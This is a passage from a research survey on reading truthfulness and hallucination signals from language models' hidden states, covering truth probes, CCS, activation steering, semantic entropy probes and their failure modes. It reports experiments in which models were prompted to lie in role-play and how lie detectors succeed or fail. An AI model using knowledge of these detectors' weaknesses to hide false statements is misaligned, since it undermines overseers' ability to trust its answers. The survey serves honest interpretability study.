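Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used the simpler method of training with labels. They argued that a model needs to track truth to predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a writer is likely to add that this is an old misconception. A model may still write something that it can recognize as false, because it writes one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", there are few true ways to finish the sentence.

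They collected 6,084 statements on six topics. For five of these, they took facts from a table and made false versions by substituting a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth, scientific facts, they had ChatGPT write true statements and their opposites, which two people checked. They fed each statement to Meta's OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, both of which have 32 layers, and recorded the activations at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32.

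The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not learn facts about the test topic. The table shows the classifier's accuracy at the best layer for each model.

| Topic left out of training | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama 2 7B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% |
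| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 83% |

These averages are slightly inflated because the best layer was chosen using the test results. The last layer averaged 64% for OPT and 71% for Llama. The same classifier reached only 54% when it used BERT's representations of the sentences, so the wording alone revealed little about whether a sentence was true. Asking OPT directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, also gave about 54%.

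The probability of the whole sentence was also a poor guide to truth. OPT assigned "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", mainly because it is shorter. The classifier gave the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.90. It did less well on statements that OPT had generated.

### Changing activations to get truer answers

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) changed a model's activations while it answered questions, to test whether a truth direction affects what the model writes. They worked with attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For every head in Meta's LLaMA 7B, they trained a linear probe to separate true from false answers to *TruthfulQA* questions. Many probes did no better than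 chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time.

They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and changed their activations at every token:

new activation = old activation + α σ θ

Here θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α sets the strength of the change. The table shows the effect on answers to *TruthfulQA* questions that the researchers had not used to find the directions. The last column is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

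| Model | Truthful, before and after | Truthful × informative, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% |

Alpaca and Vicuna, versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, gained more than LLaMA, but the researchers used half of the questions to find directions for Alpaca and Vicuna and only 5% for LLaMA. The often-quoted improvement from 32.5% to 65.1% is in Alpaca's combined score, although the paper's abstract calls it truthfulness.

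Some of the improvement comes from models declining to answer. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and models wrote it more often as the intervention became stronger. This probably explains much of the gap between Vicuna's two scores. Putting solved examples in LLaMA's prompt gave a combined score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention and 51.4% for both together.

The size of the improvement depended on the direction. In a separate comparison, LLaMA's combined score rose from 30.5% to only 31.2% with random directions, to 33.4% with the direction found by CCS, and to 42.3% with the difference between averages. The same directions also raised multiple-choice accuracy on other datasets, from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions from real Google searches and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. This is evidence that the intervention did more than teach LLaMA the style of *TruthfulQA* answers.

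Li and colleagues also report that the probes were 40 points more accurate than LLaMA's written answers, and they interpret this gap as knowledge that the model fails to express. The comparison exaggerates the gap because a probe choosing between true and false would be right about half the time by chance, while a guess at an open question is usually wrong.

### Why probes failed on the word "not"

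In July 2023, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann published *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on negated statements, made by inserting "not" into ordinary ones. The classifier failed to generalize to these statements, according to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024). Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that accompanies truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

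One such feature could be how closely two names are associated. "Beijing" is associated with "China" in both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China", so a probe that detected association would label both true. The statements contradict each other, so a probe that labels both true is not detecting the model's beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell's published examples could not have exposed this problem, because only two were negated and both were false. A classifier that labeled every negated statement false would have got them right.

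Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran datasets of simple true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers through three sizes of Llama 2. They plotted the models' hidden states along the two directions in which those states varied most. In the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, the true and false statements in each dataset formed separate clusters.

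However, the direction from the false cluster to the true one varied with the type of statement. In a middle layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for city statements and their negations were roughly at right angles. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in that model but matched in the 70-billion-parameter one. Marks and Tegmark take this as evidence that larger models develop more general representations of truth.

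Including statements and their opposites in the training data made probes generalize better. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly labeled more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. These probes cannot simply have been detecting probable text. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. Across the negated city statements, the correlation between truth and the probability the largest model gave a statement was −0.63.

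Marks and Tegmark also tested whether changing activations could make the model label false statements about Spanish words as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "TRUE" as confidently as a true one. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they calculated a direction from statements about cities and their negations by taking the difference between the average true and average false hidden states. Changing activations along this direction scored 0.85, and the reverse experiment, making true statements look false, scored 0.97. The direction from an ordinary linear probe trained on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, so a direction that classifies statements well need not be one the model relies on.

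But a large effect does not prove that a direction represents truth either. Marks and Tegmark calculated another direction from nonfactual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. This direction scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, although probes trained on the text were poor at recognizing true statements. The researchers could not explain this result.

Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures on negated statements. They model the hidden state of a statement as:

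activation ≈ topic average + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p, the statement's polarity, is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both ordinary and negated statements. The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, points from false to true for ordinary statements and from true to false for negated ones.

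A probe trained only on ordinary statements will learn roughly t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, the step from false to true is proportional to t_G − t_P, so the difference in the probe's score between true and false ones is proportional to:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G and t_P have the same length, the probe cannot separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe gets them backwards. The same algebra explains the right angles and opposite directions that Marks and Tegmark observed, because t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P are at right angles when the two lengths are equal and nearly opposite when t_P is much longer.

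Training on both kinds of statement can separate the two directions. In Llama 3 8B, t_G had an AUROC of 0.98 on a mixture of ordinary and negated statements, and similar directions appeared in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models. On topics left out of training, Bürger and colleagues' classifier was right 93.9% of the time, and an ordinary linear probe trained on the same data was right 94.6% of the time. The negated examples therefore seem to have mattered more than the new method, at least for simple statements. But the new method did better than the ordinary probe on statements joined by "and" or "or", which neither had seen in training.

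Bürger and colleagues' classifier also did better at detecting lies. They gave Llama 3 8B a set of 26 role-playing scenarios, each with one version in which the model had a reason to lie. In one, it played an estate agent who had to sell a house with hidden termites. The classifier correctly labeled 94% of the clear lies and clearly truthful replies, compared with 79% for the ordinary probe and 73% for CCS.

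Two details make this result less conclusive. Half of the 208 replies were left out because they were ambiguous. In the termite scenario, the prompt states that the house has termites, so a classifier could succeed by detecting that the reply contradicts the prompt, which is easier than detecting that it contradicts something the model learned in training.

### Whether CCS finds knowledge or just a prominent feature

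Adding negated examples can fix a labeled probe, but CCS already uses both a statement and its opposite. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that CCS has a different problem, which is that many features besides knowledge satisfy its two conditions equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues' proof works as follows. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, with a value of 1 or 0. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. A CCS loss of zero therefore does not show that a probe has found knowledge. They acknowledge that the proof does not show that a linear probe could compute any such property, or that training would find it.

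Their experiments show that this can happen. They gave Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, which shows that the activations contained their sentiment.

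The probe must have used a combination of the added word and the proposed answer, because both versions of a question contain "Banana" and a probe that detected only that word would give them the same output, which would not satisfy the consistency term. Hidden states evidently contain many combinations like this one, which makes it less plausible that truth is one of only a few features with the right structure.

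Real data would rarely contain a stray "Banana", so the researchers next added an opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice classified texts by topic in the examples, and always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, and nearly half of them gave Alice's answer on new texts about companies. The other unsupervised methods were mostly still accurate.

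These results do not prove that the probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film-review experiment, a probe might only detect whether her opinion and the proposed answer use the same word. Under either explanation, CCS had found something other than the right answer. The effect also depended on the model, and with one trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the result was equally clear.

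The wording of the prompt affected the results even without any deliberate distraction. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each *TruthfulQA* question literally made the unsupervised probes more accurate. The researchers saw no principled way to decide which prompt reveals what the model knows.

Burns and colleagues had already reported that a simpler method did nearly as well as CCS. It takes the difference between the hidden states of each question's two versions and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Burns and colleagues saw this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature. Farquhar and colleagues concluded instead that CCS finds whatever is prominent. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the hidden assumption is that knowledge is the second most prominent feature, after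 the difference between "Yes" and "No", which CCS removes.

The dispute is partly about how many truth-like features a model has. Burns had suggested there would be few enough to list and check. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting text from the internet requires information about what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs would be roughly consistent, so adding more logical conditions to the loss might not single out the model's own beliefs.

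*Truth is Universal* answers the negation objection but not this one. Its method avoids the ambiguity by using labels to choose the direction, but CCS was meant to work without labels.

### Truth, belief and uncertainty

A probe trained on labelled statements learns to predict the labels. On simple, uncontroversial statements, the truth, common opinion and the model's beliefs nearly always agree, so high accuracy cannot show which of them the probe detects. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate truth from being "commonly believed", and most of Bürger and colleagues' training statements were also uncontroversial.

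Popular misconceptions can be used to separate truth from common opinion. The most relevant evidence is the *TruthfulQA* intervention, which made models less likely to repeat misconceptions, although its directions came from answers to the same kind of question. Separating truth from the model's beliefs would require facts that the model has learned wrongly. This is difficult even with labeled probes because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows.

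None of these probes was trained to detect uncertainty. A score near 0.5 could mean that the model has no information about a statement, or that it has information the probe cannot read. CCS scores are harder to interpret, because the method's confidence term penalizes scores near 0.5 even when the model has no information about the answer. Azaria and Mitchell recognize that it may be more useful to know whether a model is sure than whether a statement is true. They suggest raising the score needed to accept a statement as true, which would require calibration, or accepting it only when several classifiers agree.

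Researchers were still testing truth directions in 2026. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines whether the directions stay consistent when statements are transformed logically and whether they carry over to question answering. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) deals with failures in role-play, the setting Bürger and colleagues had tested, and with spurious correlations, the problem Levinstein and Herrmann had raised. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) returns to the search for a method without labels. It cites a 2026 paper by Cheang and colleagues, who claim in their title that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". If so, a probe may mostly detect whether the model is recalling something it has learned. That would help to find random guesses, but a well-learned misconception could still look like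 a fact.

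## Detecting hallucinations from hidden states in 2024

To warn a user about a likely error, a probe has to classify what the model itself writes. This is harder than classifying prepared statements, because a model writes answers it gives a high probability, so its mistakes tend to be plausible. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had already performed worse on statements that OPT generated. Mielke and colleagues had also predicted a model's own errors from its internal state with BlenderBot, as had Kadavath and colleagues with P(IK). By 2024, researchers had capable open models, and they began to study where in an answer the signal appears and whether it carries over to new kinds of question.

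### How right and wrong answers move the hidden state

Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, still used answers supplied by datasets, but placed each one after its question. They recorded the final-layer hidden state of Llama 2 models at three points: at the end of the question (s₁), after a wrong answer (s₂) and after a right answer (s₃). They then calculated what they called an awareness score:

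awareness = cos(s₁, s₂) − cos(s₁, s₃)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive score therefore means the right answer moved the hidden state further than the wrong one did.

On *TruthfulQA*, the average score was 0.051 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.039 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.035 for the 7-billion-parameter chat version. With 817 questions, these averages are clearly above zero, but they are poor predictors of the score on any single question. The published test statistics imply that the 7-billion-parameter model's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.14. If those scores roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of them were negative.

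The sign of the effect also changed with the data. On questions from HaluEval, a collection of right and made-up answers, the chat model's average was −0.162, so the wrong answers moved its hidden state further. Duan and colleagues list this large negative effect as not significant because they tested only whether the average was above zero. When they put a relevant Wikipedia passage before the question, the average rose to 0.074. The hidden states evidently differed between right and wrong answers, but someone without an answer key could not have known which kind of answer would move them further.

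### Predicting disagreement without sampling

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers to a question differ in meaning. Estimating it requires about ten answers per question. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether a probe could predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state. If it could, a system would need the ten answers only while collecting the probe's training data.

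For each training question, the researchers had the model write its most probable answer and recorded the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. They then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and calculated the entropy by counting how many fell into each group of meanings. A threshold γ divided the questions into those with low and high entropy. The researchers chose the γ that made each group as uniform as possible, by minimizing

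Σ (H − mean of low group)², over the low group, + Σ (H − mean of high group)², over the high group

Here H is the entropy of a question. For four questions with entropies of 0, 0.3, 1.8 and 2.2, the best threshold lies between 0.3 and 1.8. That split gives a total of about 0.13, while the other two possible splits give about 1.9 and 2.0.

A linear probe, trained with logistic regression as is usual, then learned to predict the high or low label from the hidden state. The training sets had 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for full sentences. The method doesn't require an answer key, so any collection of suitable questions would work.

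Kossen and colleagues read the hidden state at the last ordinary token of the answer and at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the later layers, the probes at the end of the answer predicted the high or low label with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. Probes at the end of the prompt did only slightly worse, and they let a system decline to answer before generating any tokens.

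One of the highest scores was on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Many of these are yes-no questions, whose answers leave little room for different meanings, and Kossen and colleagues point out that a probe could do well there just by recognizing the type of question. In another experiment, Llama 2 7B received a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although its training data contained no such passages. This result rules out some accidental patterns as explanations for the probe's success, but the passage makes a question visibly easier, as the rodeo article did in the P(IK) experiments.

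The more important test was whether these probes could detect wrong answers. They were compared with accuracy probes, which had the same design and amount of training data but learned from labels marking each answer as correct or incorrect. On the datasets that supplied the training questions, the two kinds of probe performed about equally well. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the entropy probe's AUROC ranged from 0.020 lower to 0.028 higher than the accuracy probe's.

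The entropy probes outperformed the accuracy probes on unfamiliar datasets in all six cases. The researchers trained each probe on one of four question sets and tested it on the other three. The entropy probes' advantage was 10.5 points for Mistral 7B, 9.9 for Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 for Llama 2 7B and 6.2 for Llama 3 70B. For Llama 2 70B it was 7.9 points in one setting and 2.2 in the other.

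Kossen and colleagues found that their probes predicted semantic entropy more accurately than accuracy probes predicted correctness. They suggest that entropy is easier to learn because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world. An accuracy probe may also learn something specific to its training set, such as a subject on which the model does badly. Grading mistakes could also contribute to the gap. The researchers graded short answers by their word overlap with the reference answer, and mistakes in the training data would harm only the accuracy probes.

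Full sampling remained more accurate than either kind of probe. This is expected, because the entropy probe is trained to approximate a score that sampling measures directly. Both sampling and the entropy probe miss errors that the model repeats every time, which an accuracy probe could in principle learn to detect.

*INSIDE* (2024), a conference paper from the same year, combines sampling with hidden states in a different way. It proposes EigenScore, which measures how far apart the hidden states of several sampled answers are. Roughly,

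EigenScore = (1/K) Σ ln λᵢ

K is the number of answers, and each eigenvalue λᵢ measures how widely the hidden states spread along one of K independent directions. For two answers, the score is 0 if both eigenvalues are 1 and about −4.6 if both are 0.01, so a higher score means more disagreement. The reasoning behind *INSIDE* is that hidden states retain information about meaning that words and token probabilities lose.

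EigenScore needs no training, but it still requires sampling several answers. Its advantage over methods that compare the answers as text is also doubtful. In *The Illusion of Progress*, it fell behind semantic entropy, one such method, when GPT-4o mini was used instead of word matching to judge correctness.

### Reading the words that contain the answer

Most earlier probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt or response. But a chat model may answer a question with "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", and by the end of that sentence the hidden state may reflect the punctuation more than the answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, therefore looked for the exact answer tokens, which are the tokens that would change whether the response is correct if they were changed.

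The experiments used Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and the instruction-tuned versions of both. The ten datasets covered trivia, film roles, arithmetic, common sense and other tasks, and the models could answer at any length. A linear probe, trained separately for each task, predicted whether a response was correct. The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models on trivia, pronoun resolution and mathematics problems.

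| Signal | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: pronouns | Mistral: math | Llama: trivia | Llama: pronouns | Llama: math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

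The probe did better in every column when it read the exact answer instead of the last token, by as much as 0.18. The signal was already fairly strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the answer. Before the answer, a probe can detect only whether the model is likely to succeed, because the model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another.

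On trivia, the full results are less favorable to hidden states than the table suggests. In the Mistral model without instruction training, the lowest token probability in the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85, and the probe had 0.84. In the equivalent Llama model, both had 0.82. Instruction training lowered the AUROC for token probabilities to 0.74 in Mistral and 0.79 in Llama, but hardly changed the probe's. Much of the probe's advantage on trivia therefore came from token probabilities getting worse, which fits the evidence that post-training disturbs calibration. On pronouns and mathematics, the probe did much better than token probabilities even without instruction training.

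The way Orgad and colleagues found the exact answers may also have helped the probe. On factual questions, a program located a right answer by matching it to the answer key, while a language model had to extract a wrong one. If the two procedures tend to select slightly different tokens, a probe could use that difference to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers dropped responses from which they could extract no valid answer, and in a separate check the models found the exact answers in their own responses 95% to 99% of the time. A practical system has no answer key, so it would need to have the model find the exact answers this way.

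### Transfer between tasks

*The Geometry of Truth* and *Truth is Universal* had suggested that one direction in the hidden states might represent truth in general. Orgad and colleagues tested this by training a probe on each of their ten datasets and applying it to the other nine. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, which could be taken as initial support for a general truth signal.

Their scoring was generous, however. They reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranked answers backwards on a new task, with an AUROC of 0.3, would count as 0.7. This makes sense for finding shared structure, but someone using the probe would not know that its warnings were reversed. Even with this scoring, the transferred probes rarely did better than the lowest logit in the exact answer, which requires no training.

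Probes did transfer between some tasks that call for similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another or from one test of common sense to another. A probe trained on trivia also worked on mathematics problems, but one trained on mathematics did not work on trivia, and the researchers could not explain why. They conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of correctness rather than a single universal one.

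This conflicts less with the earlier work on truth directions than it seems to. Bürger and colleagues trained on short statements that were simply true or false. Here "correct" covers a wider range of things, since a response can be wrong because of a calculation slip in a mathematics problem or a stereotype about a pronoun. But these are the errors that users care about, and a direction found in statements about cities may not help detect them.

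The entropy probes do not remove the difficulty either. Kossen and colleagues tested transfer among four datasets of factual questions, and Orgad and colleagues also found some transfer between datasets of that kind. Neither experiment shows whether a probe trained on the entropy of trivia answers would work on arithmetic. For now, a correctness probe is safest to use on the task it was trained on.

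### When a model has the right answer but gives a wrong one

Researchers can also use a probe to choose between answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one their probe scored highest. When asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, the instruction-trained Mistral model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once. The probe gave "Blaenavon" the higher score.

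The table shows how often each way of choosing an answer was right on trivia.

| Model | Most probable token at each step | Most frequent of 30 answers | Highest probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 65% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 68% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 69% | 71% | 73% |

The probe was slightly better than a majority vote for the instruction-trained models, but no better for the original models. It helped more in mathematics, where the instruction-trained Mistral model reached 70% accuracy with the probe, compared with 57% with a majority vote.

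The gains are much larger on questions like the one about Wales, where the model usually gives the same wrong answer but sometimes the right one. On trivia questions of this kind, using the probe to choose among the instruction-trained Mistral model's 30 sampled answers gave the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 15% for choosing a sample at random. This comparison makes the probe look better than it is. If 29 samples are "Caerleon" and one is the correct "Blaenavon", a random sample is right once in 30 times, but choosing at random between the two names would be right half the time.

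On easier questions, which the model usually but not always answered correctly, the probe chose a right answer 89% of the time, more often than it would have by choosing at random among the different answers. But the majority vote was right 99% of the time on those questions, so the probe also passed over some correct answers. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a way to study the gap between what a model encodes and what it writes, and do not recommend it as a way to fix errors.

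They also trained probes to predict how a model would behave over the 30 samples. Each probe's only input was the hidden states from the model's most probable response to a trivia question. The AUROCs below cover all four models.

| Behavior over 30 samples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Right in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 0.61–0.68 |
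| The same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |

The probes easily recognized scattered guesses, which is consistent with the success of the entropy probes, but they had much more trouble with repeated errors. Sampling also misses repeated errors, so detecting them is where the probes would have been most useful.

*Inside-Out*, the 2025 paper that includes the Volvo question, shares five authors with this work and studies the gap more systematically. It counts how often a score ranks a right answer above a wrong one for the same question, which avoids the problem of unequal sample counts. By this measure, its probe's advantage over token probabilities was much larger for Gemma than for Llama. The Volvo question also shows a limit of choosing among samples. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, so a probe that favored this right answer could not select it.

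### Signals for familiar names

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*, investigated what the hidden states represent when a model gives a right answer. They took the hidden state of the name in a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" and passed it through the model's output layer, which normally predicts the next token. They then checked whether the model's eventual answer, here "Apple", was among the 50 highest-scoring tokens. If it was, the answer was apparently already linked to the name.

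In a Llama 2 chat model, this was true of 81% of right answers (226 of 278) and 24% of wrong ones (21 of 87). Chen and colleagues then measured how strongly an answer was linked to each word of the prompt. Right answers tended to have strong links to a few words, while wrong ones had weaker links spread over many. A score based on this pattern separated true from false answers with an AUROC of up to 0.76.

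A link between a name and an answer is evidence that the model has learned something about the name, but the link may belong to a different fact. Two studies of individual features inside models clarify this problem. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, published in late 2024, Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Gemma 2 models, they found some features that respond to familiar names, such as those of well-known athletes and films, and others that respond to unfamiliar names. Changing the strength of these features could make a chat model decline questions about familiar names or invent details about unfamiliar ones. This shows that the features influence the model's behavior, which an ordinary probe cannot establish.

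Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One group of features promotes declining to answer and is active by default. Features for familiar names suppress that group, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown person. This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact it needs. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Anthropic's explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the features for declining.

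### Truth or recall

Errors like the one about Karpathy underlie an objection to reading truth from hidden states. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned about a subject. A model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago is drawing on a real association, because he lived and worked there, but he was born in Honolulu. If the model produces right answers by the same process, a probe may be unable to distinguish them from errors like this.

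To test this, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 sentences to complete, each about a named subject. They prevented later tokens from using information from the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change means the prediction depended on the name. They classed an error as "associated" if the change was greater than the average for right answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

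They trained separate detectors to distinguish right answers from each kind of error. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Signal | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Hidden states of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
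| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. Page views, in the last row, come from outside the model, yet they detected unassociated errors nearly as well as Llama's hidden states did, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.93. Much of what the probes detect could therefore be that the question is about an obscure person.

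Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's mistakes, but they were concentrated among well-known subjects. For roughly the least popular third of subjects, nearly all the errors were unassociated.

In the most popular group, 52% of the answers were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors were associated ones, which probes miss. People probably ask about well-known subjects more often than obscure ones, which would make associated errors more common in practice than in this test.

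The objection also applies to training models to decline. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, compared with 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the questions that had led to them.

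Part of the contrast follows from how the researchers defined the two kinds of error. They classed errors as unassociated when the prediction depended little on the name, so any signal that reflects this dependence will separate these errors from typical right answers. They acknowledge this for attention, which they had used to assign the labels. As a further check, they altered the hidden states of the name and of the last token, and found that this again affected right answers and associated errors in similar ways.

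The experiment's last-token probe also used only the final layer and apparently read the end of the prompt, before the answer. Orgad and colleagues had found the strongest signal in the middle to later layers, at the answer itself. A probe placed there might separate associated errors from right answers better than 0.69, although the problem would probably not disappear, given the low figures for repeated errors in their own experiment.

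*Inside-Out* offers some evidence that hidden states contain more than a sign of recall. Its probe gave "BMW" a very low score on the Volvo question, although that answer was stable and based on a real association. But this was a single example chosen to show such a gap. A general advantage in ranking answers to the same question could also reflect recall, because a probe could favor the answer most strongly linked to the question, which would often be the right one.

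Work from 2026 supports a middle position. Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own hidden states had a small advantage on factual questions, which fits a signal of whether the model retrieved a particular fact. Retrieval is useful evidence of correctness, since a model that retrieves nothing can only guess, but the model may have retrieved the wrong fact. A more direct test would pair each associated error with the right answer to the same question and check which one a probe at the exact answer scores higher. Neither *Inside-Out* nor Cheang and colleagues ran that comparison.

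## Who did the work, where it appeared and how fast it grew

The main experiments on what models know came from about twenty universities and research institutes and a handful of AI companies. Most of these papers circulated as preprints for months before a conference or journal published them, so the table gives the month each first appeared. The last column gives the minimum access each method needs. "Text" means the researcher only has to be able to send the model questions, "probabilities" means the provider must also return token probabilities, and "weights" means the researcher has to read hidden states or retrain the model.

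| Paper | Group | First appeared | Venue | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Carnegie Mellon, Bosch | Dec 2020 | TACL 2021 | Probabilities |
| Mielke and colleagues | Johns Hopkins, Facebook | Dec 2020 | TACL 2022 | Weights |
| Lin and colleagues, on stated confidence | Oxford, OpenAI | May 2022 | TMLR 2022 | Text, plus a fine-tuning service |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Anthropic | Jul 2022 | Preprint | Probabilities; weights for P(IK) |
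| Burns and colleagues | Berkeley, Peking University | Dec 2022 | ICLR 2023 | Weights |
| Kuhn and colleagues | Oxford | Feb 2023 | ICLR 2023 | Probabilities |
| *SelfCheckGPT* | Cambridge | Mar 2023 | EMNLP 2023 | Text |
| Azaria and Mitchell | Ariel University, Carnegie Mellon | Apr 2023 | Findings of EMNLP 2023 | Weights |
| Tian and colleagues | Harvard, Stanford | May 2023 | EMNLP 2023 | Text |
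| Yin and colleagues | Fudan, National University of Singapore | May 2023 | Findings of ACL 2023 | Text |
| Li and colleagues | Harvard | Jun 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 | Weights |
| Xiong and colleagues | National University of Singapore, HKUST, EPFL | Jun 2023 | ICLR 2024 | Text |
| Marks and Tegmark | Northeastern, MIT | Oct 2023 | COLM 2024 | Weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | HKUST, Illinois | Nov 2023 | NAACL 2024 | Weights |
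| Yang and colleagues | Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan, Carnegie Mellon | Dec 2023 | NeurIPS 2024 | Weights |
| Farquhar and colleagues, on CCS | Google DeepMind | Dec 2023 | Preprint | Weights |
| *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* | Fudan, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Jan 2024 | ICML 2024 | Weights |
| Gekhman and colleagues, on new facts | Technion, Google Research | May 2024 | EMNLP 2024 | Weights |
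| Farquhar and colleagues, on semantic entropy | Oxford | Jun 2024 | *Nature* | Text |
| Kossen and colleagues | Oxford | Jun 2024 | Preprint | Weights |
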